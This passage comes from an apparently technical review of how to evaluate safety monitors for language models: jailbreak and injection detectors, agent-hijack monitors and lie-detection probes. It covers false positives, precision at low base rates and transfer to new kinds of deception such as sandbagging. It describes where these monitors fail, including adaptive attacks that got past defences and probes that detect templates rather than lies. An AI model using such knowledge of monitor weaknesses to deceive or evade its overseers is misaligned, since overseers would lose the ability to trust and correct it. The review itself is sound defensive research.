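*Beyond AUROC* measured this effect by setting thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, aiming for a 5% false positive rate, and applying them to ToxicChat, a collection of messages from real chatbot users. For MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, the false positive rate was 12% on Llama-3, 24% on Llama-2, 25% on Vicuna and 27% on Mistral. Sampling error from 200 calibration prompts is only about 1.5 points, so it can't explain the excess. Setting the thresholds on real user messages controlled false positives better, but it also showed that some detectors missed most attacks in certain families despite a high AUC.

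A calibration run with no false positives also doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate on new kinds of data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studies guardrails that compare texts for similarity. A calibrated threshold produced no false positives on 192 harmless replies from each of two language models. If those replies were independent draws from future traffic, the false positive rate for each model would be at most 1.5% with 95% confidence. On harmless replies with new request templates and source formats, the rate was 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other.

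Fomin's probe has a similar problem. At a threshold of 0.5, its false positive rate was 0.4% on Dolly and 17.4% on Enron. At a stricter threshold, which flagged 0.4% of prompts across the five all-benign datasets, recall fell from 71% to 20% on jailbreaks and from 79% to 12% on password extraction. Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Fomin chose the threshold on the same benign prompts. Liu did the same when comparing injection detectors and notes that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose the threshold in advance.

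Scores can also be misleading when read as probabilities. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a guardrail's decision was correct. The models ranked decisions well on held-out datasets, but even for the best-calibrated combination, confidence and accuracy differed by about 20 points on average.

An operator can control false alarms without labels if attacks are rare. If the threshold flags a share α of recent traffic, and attacks make up a share π of recent traffic, the false positive rate is at most α/(1 − π). With α at 1% and π at 2%, the limit is 1.02%, as long as the traffic stays the same. This method doesn't measure recall, which could be very low at that threshold.

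### When attacks are rare

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of messages that are attacks (the base rate), R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Fomin's probe had an average recall of 73.2% on the all-malicious datasets and an average false positive rate of 6.5% on the all-benign ones. If both held in use, 100,000 messages would produce the following alarms:

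| Share of attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47%, as in the benchmark | 34,404 | 3,445 | 91% |
| 1% | 732 | 6,435 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 73 | 6,494 | 1.1% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the operator would get about 89 false alarms for each attack caught. Precision would also vary with the type of benign traffic, from 15% if the false positive rate were as low as on Dolly to 0.4% if it were as high as on Enron. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.07% with no loss of recall. Showing this rate with 95% confidence would take about 4,100 benign messages from the new source with no false alarms.

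Published evaluations rarely reflect such base rates. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited 11 evaluations of detectors that examine records of an agent's actions. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in the test sets that also contained harmless ones. One of the researchers' own detectors had an AUC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision was 7.6%. Changing only the mix of harmless sessions moved that precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. In *PIDS-Bench*, a detector ranked prompts almost perfectly, yet its precision fell from 89% to 7% when attacks went from one input in ten to one in a thousand.

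The precision a company needs depends on what an alarm triggers. *PromptShield* (2025) argues that no model provider would be keen to block 3% of harmless use. But if an alarm only sends the message to a slower, more accurate classifier, a 6.5% false positive rate may be tolerable. Kramár and colleagues found that pairing a probe with a prompted language model in this way gave high accuracy with little compute. Since operators seldom know the base rate, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates.

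### Lie detectors

Lie detection is a hard test for claims about new data, because people disagree about what counts as the same kind of lie and few datasets exist. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements. They presented each statement to the language model Gemma-2-9B as if it were the model's own reply, under an instruction to be either honest or deceptive, and trained the probes to detect which instruction the model had received. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of replies the model wrote itself, with lies told under pressure, in games and in role-play.

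The standard probe had a mean AUC of 0.689, with a standard deviation of 0.165 across datasets. Its AUC ranged from 0.984 on a game of persuasion to 0.374, worse than guessing, on questions from the MASK benchmark that press the model to lie about facts it knows. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect these lies, but a probe trained on other datasets did not capture it.

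Unlike LODO, this design tests one fixed probe on all ten datasets, so overlapping training sets cannot correlate the scores. With the datasets as units, the 95% t interval for the mean is 0.57 to 0.81, and the prediction interval for one new dataset is 0.30 to 1. Both intervals are probably too narrow because five of the ten datasets come from MASK.

Natarajan and colleagues also varied the honest and deceptive instructions used in training. The best single probe had a mean AUC of 0.721. They chose it using 50 replies from each of three of the ten datasets. They did not test on those replies, but the three datasets were no longer fully unseen. Choosing the best probe separately for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. They describe that figure as an upper limit, and it is partly due to chance. The smallest dataset has only 54 replies, so an AUC near 0.7 on it has a standard error of about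 0.07.

To test whether choosing a probe in advance to match the kind of deception works, they built synthetic datasets for 16 kinds. The matched probe beat the standard one on 12, but a sign test gives a p-value of 0.08 even if the 16 are independent. They also chose the best probe on half of each real dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. This is good evidence that the choice is stable within these ten datasets, but it provides no evidence about how the choice would perform on a new one.

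Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested transfer between kinds of lie more directly. They used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from open language models, and trained only on lies that the system prompt had ordered. With the most data and full access to activations, their probes had an average AUC of 0.99 on new statements of the same kind and 0.67 on other kinds:

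| Kind of lie not seen in training | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | no data |
| Denying knowledge of the answer to such a question | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | no data |
| Misdescribing itself in a game | 0.81 | no data | no data | 0.79 |

Their intervals come from eight redraws of the training and test transcripts, each run with eight random seeds. They correctly treat the redraws as the units, and report that counting all 64 runs as independent would make the intervals about half as wide. But every redraw uses the same three kinds of lie. Averaging over language models and treating the kinds of lie as the units gives a mean of 0.69 and a t interval from 0.40 to 0.98.

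AUC on familiar lies even changed in the opposite direction from AUC on new kinds. When the probe could read activations, increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised AUC on familiar lies by at least 0.05 on average but lowered it on new kinds by 0.015 to 0.028. The decline varied across language models and kinds of lie.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports much better transfer. It trained a probe on one topic at a time, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history, and the AUC was 1.000 in all six transfers between topics. But every lie came from the same role-play template, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe that detects the template would get the same perfect score, as Nyoma acknowledges. Holding out a topic does not remove this shortcut, because the template is in both the training and test data. Error bars would not reveal the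 problem either, since six identical scores have a standard deviation of zero. The mean AUC was 0.821 in a separate test that used another type of probe and changed both the language model and the way of eliciting lies.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) show how to control for wording in *The Geometry of Lies*. In the part of Liars' Bench where models deny knowing an answer, checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916 on Llama's replies, without reading any activations. The researchers therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers that used exactly the same sentence. With the wording fixed, their three main detectors, built from role-played characters, did no better on Llama than random directions might. At thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they evaluated caught half the lies on any language model. They computed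 paired intervals by resampling replies, so the intervals support comparisons only on these datasets.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained on one role-playing dataset and tested on three others. The AUCs were 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The table compares the transfer studies with the held-out datasets, kinds or topics as units:

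| Study | Held-out units | Mean AUC | 95% t interval | Strongest claim with reasonable support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | 10 datasets | 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.81 | Better than chance on average over similar datasets |
| Goyal and colleagues | 3 kinds of lie | 0.69 | 0.40 to 0.98 | Uneven transfer to these three kinds |
| Yoo and Skapars | 3 datasets | 0.73 | 0.39 to 1 | Some transfer to these three datasets |
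| Nyoma | 3 topics | 1.00 | No width | Perfect transfer between these topics with this template |

These studies share datasets, so they are not independent replications. Natarajan and colleagues drew their datasets from Liars' Bench and an earlier collection by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues and Al Zami and colleagues also used Liars' Bench, and Yoo and Skapars also used the earlier collection. Larger training sets may add to the overlap. *Telling FIBS* (2026) introduces 163,016 transcripts for training lie detectors, 76% of them built from existing datasets, including MASK. MASK would therefore not be unfamiliar data for a detector trained on these transcripts.

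### Three ways to test

LODO requires no theory about how new data will differ, so it is a good screening test and a reasonable way to compare designs. Its weakness is that many things change at once. When Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark of agent records and tested them on another, the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52. The benchmarks differed in their tools, language models and attack construction, so the cause of these AUCs cannot be determined from the scores alone.

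In a test under a named shift, the evaluator changes one property and holds the rest as constant as possible. Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of tools that a detector had seen in training. The ranking of their detectors began to change when that share fell to about 50%, and it reversed below that. They traced the reversal to inputs the detectors had not been trained on, such as a code for unknown tools. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely removed the reversal. LODO could have shown that the detectors failed, but probably not how to repair them.

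Named shifts are also a better choice when a company knows how its product will change, as with the long prompts in the Gemini study. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on one such shift, in which a language model plays characters who contradict the facts. But with named shifts, evaluators only test for changes they have thought of. A probe could pass every named test and still fail as David, Fomin and LeVi's probe did on two datasets, where it flagged nearly all harmless tool-use requests.

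Adversarial testing replaces the fixed dataset with people or programs that look for failures and use the classifier's responses to improve their attempts. Good scores on a fixed dataset do not show that a classifier can resist attackers who adapt. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Such testing is still uncommon for agent monitors. Abbasi and colleagues found it in only one of the 11 evaluations they audited.

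A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If an attack fails, there may still be a weakness that the testers did not find with the time and access they had. Adversarial tests also can't be used to estimate average performance, because the prompts are deliberately unrepresentative. A company deploying a monitor against deliberate misuse needs adversarial testing even if the LODO scores are excellent. If the scores are poor, it can postpone the expense until it has a better classifier.

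### A reporting template

A LODO report should state which claim it supports. The evaluator should write down the target quantity and any pass mark before looking at the scores, because both are easy to adjust afterwards. The right-hand column fills in the template for Fomin's main probe, using the published results and the intervals calculated from them.

| Item | What to report | Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B |
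|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | The metric, the population of datasets, and whether the claim concerns the training procedure or the final model | Average accuracy of the training procedure over public datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts, in this benchmark's mix of types |
| Datasets | Names, sizes, contents and any merging | 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts; 17 after merging Gandalf into Mosscap |
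| Lineage | Shared prompts, templates, authors and parent datasets | Gandalf and Mosscap share a system prompt; 10.5% of prompts are exact duplicates across datasets, all benign; AdvBench and HarmBench are close in activation space; other links unknown |
| Score on each dataset | Every score, with recall and false positive rate kept apart | Recall from 42.8% to 98.9% on six all-malicious datasets; false positive rate from 0.4% to 17.4% on five all-benign ones; accuracy from 63.1% to 96.7% on six mixed ones |
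| Average, interval and resampling unit | The interval for the stated target, and what varies in it | 80.6%, with a t interval of 72% to 89% (unit: dataset), or 68% to 93% with an allowance for shared training data. The published interval of 0.911 to 0.915 is for pooled AUC (unit: prompt) |
| Prediction interval | The likely range for one new dataset | Accuracy from 45% to 100%; recall on a new source of attacks from 14% to 100% |
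| Model selection | Every configuration tried, and the data that decided between them | Last layer and last token of the user's message, kept as a default after comparing seven combinations on the same held-out datasets; the best of the seven had a weighted accuracy 0.5 points higher |
| Threshold and base rate | How the evaluator set the threshold, and precision at several base rates | Fixed at 0.5; precision of about 10% if 1% of messages are attacks and 1% if 0.1% are |
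| Strongest supported claim | One of the five claims, with its premises | Accuracy of roughly 70% to 90% on average over similar datasets, if the 17 are close to independent draws |
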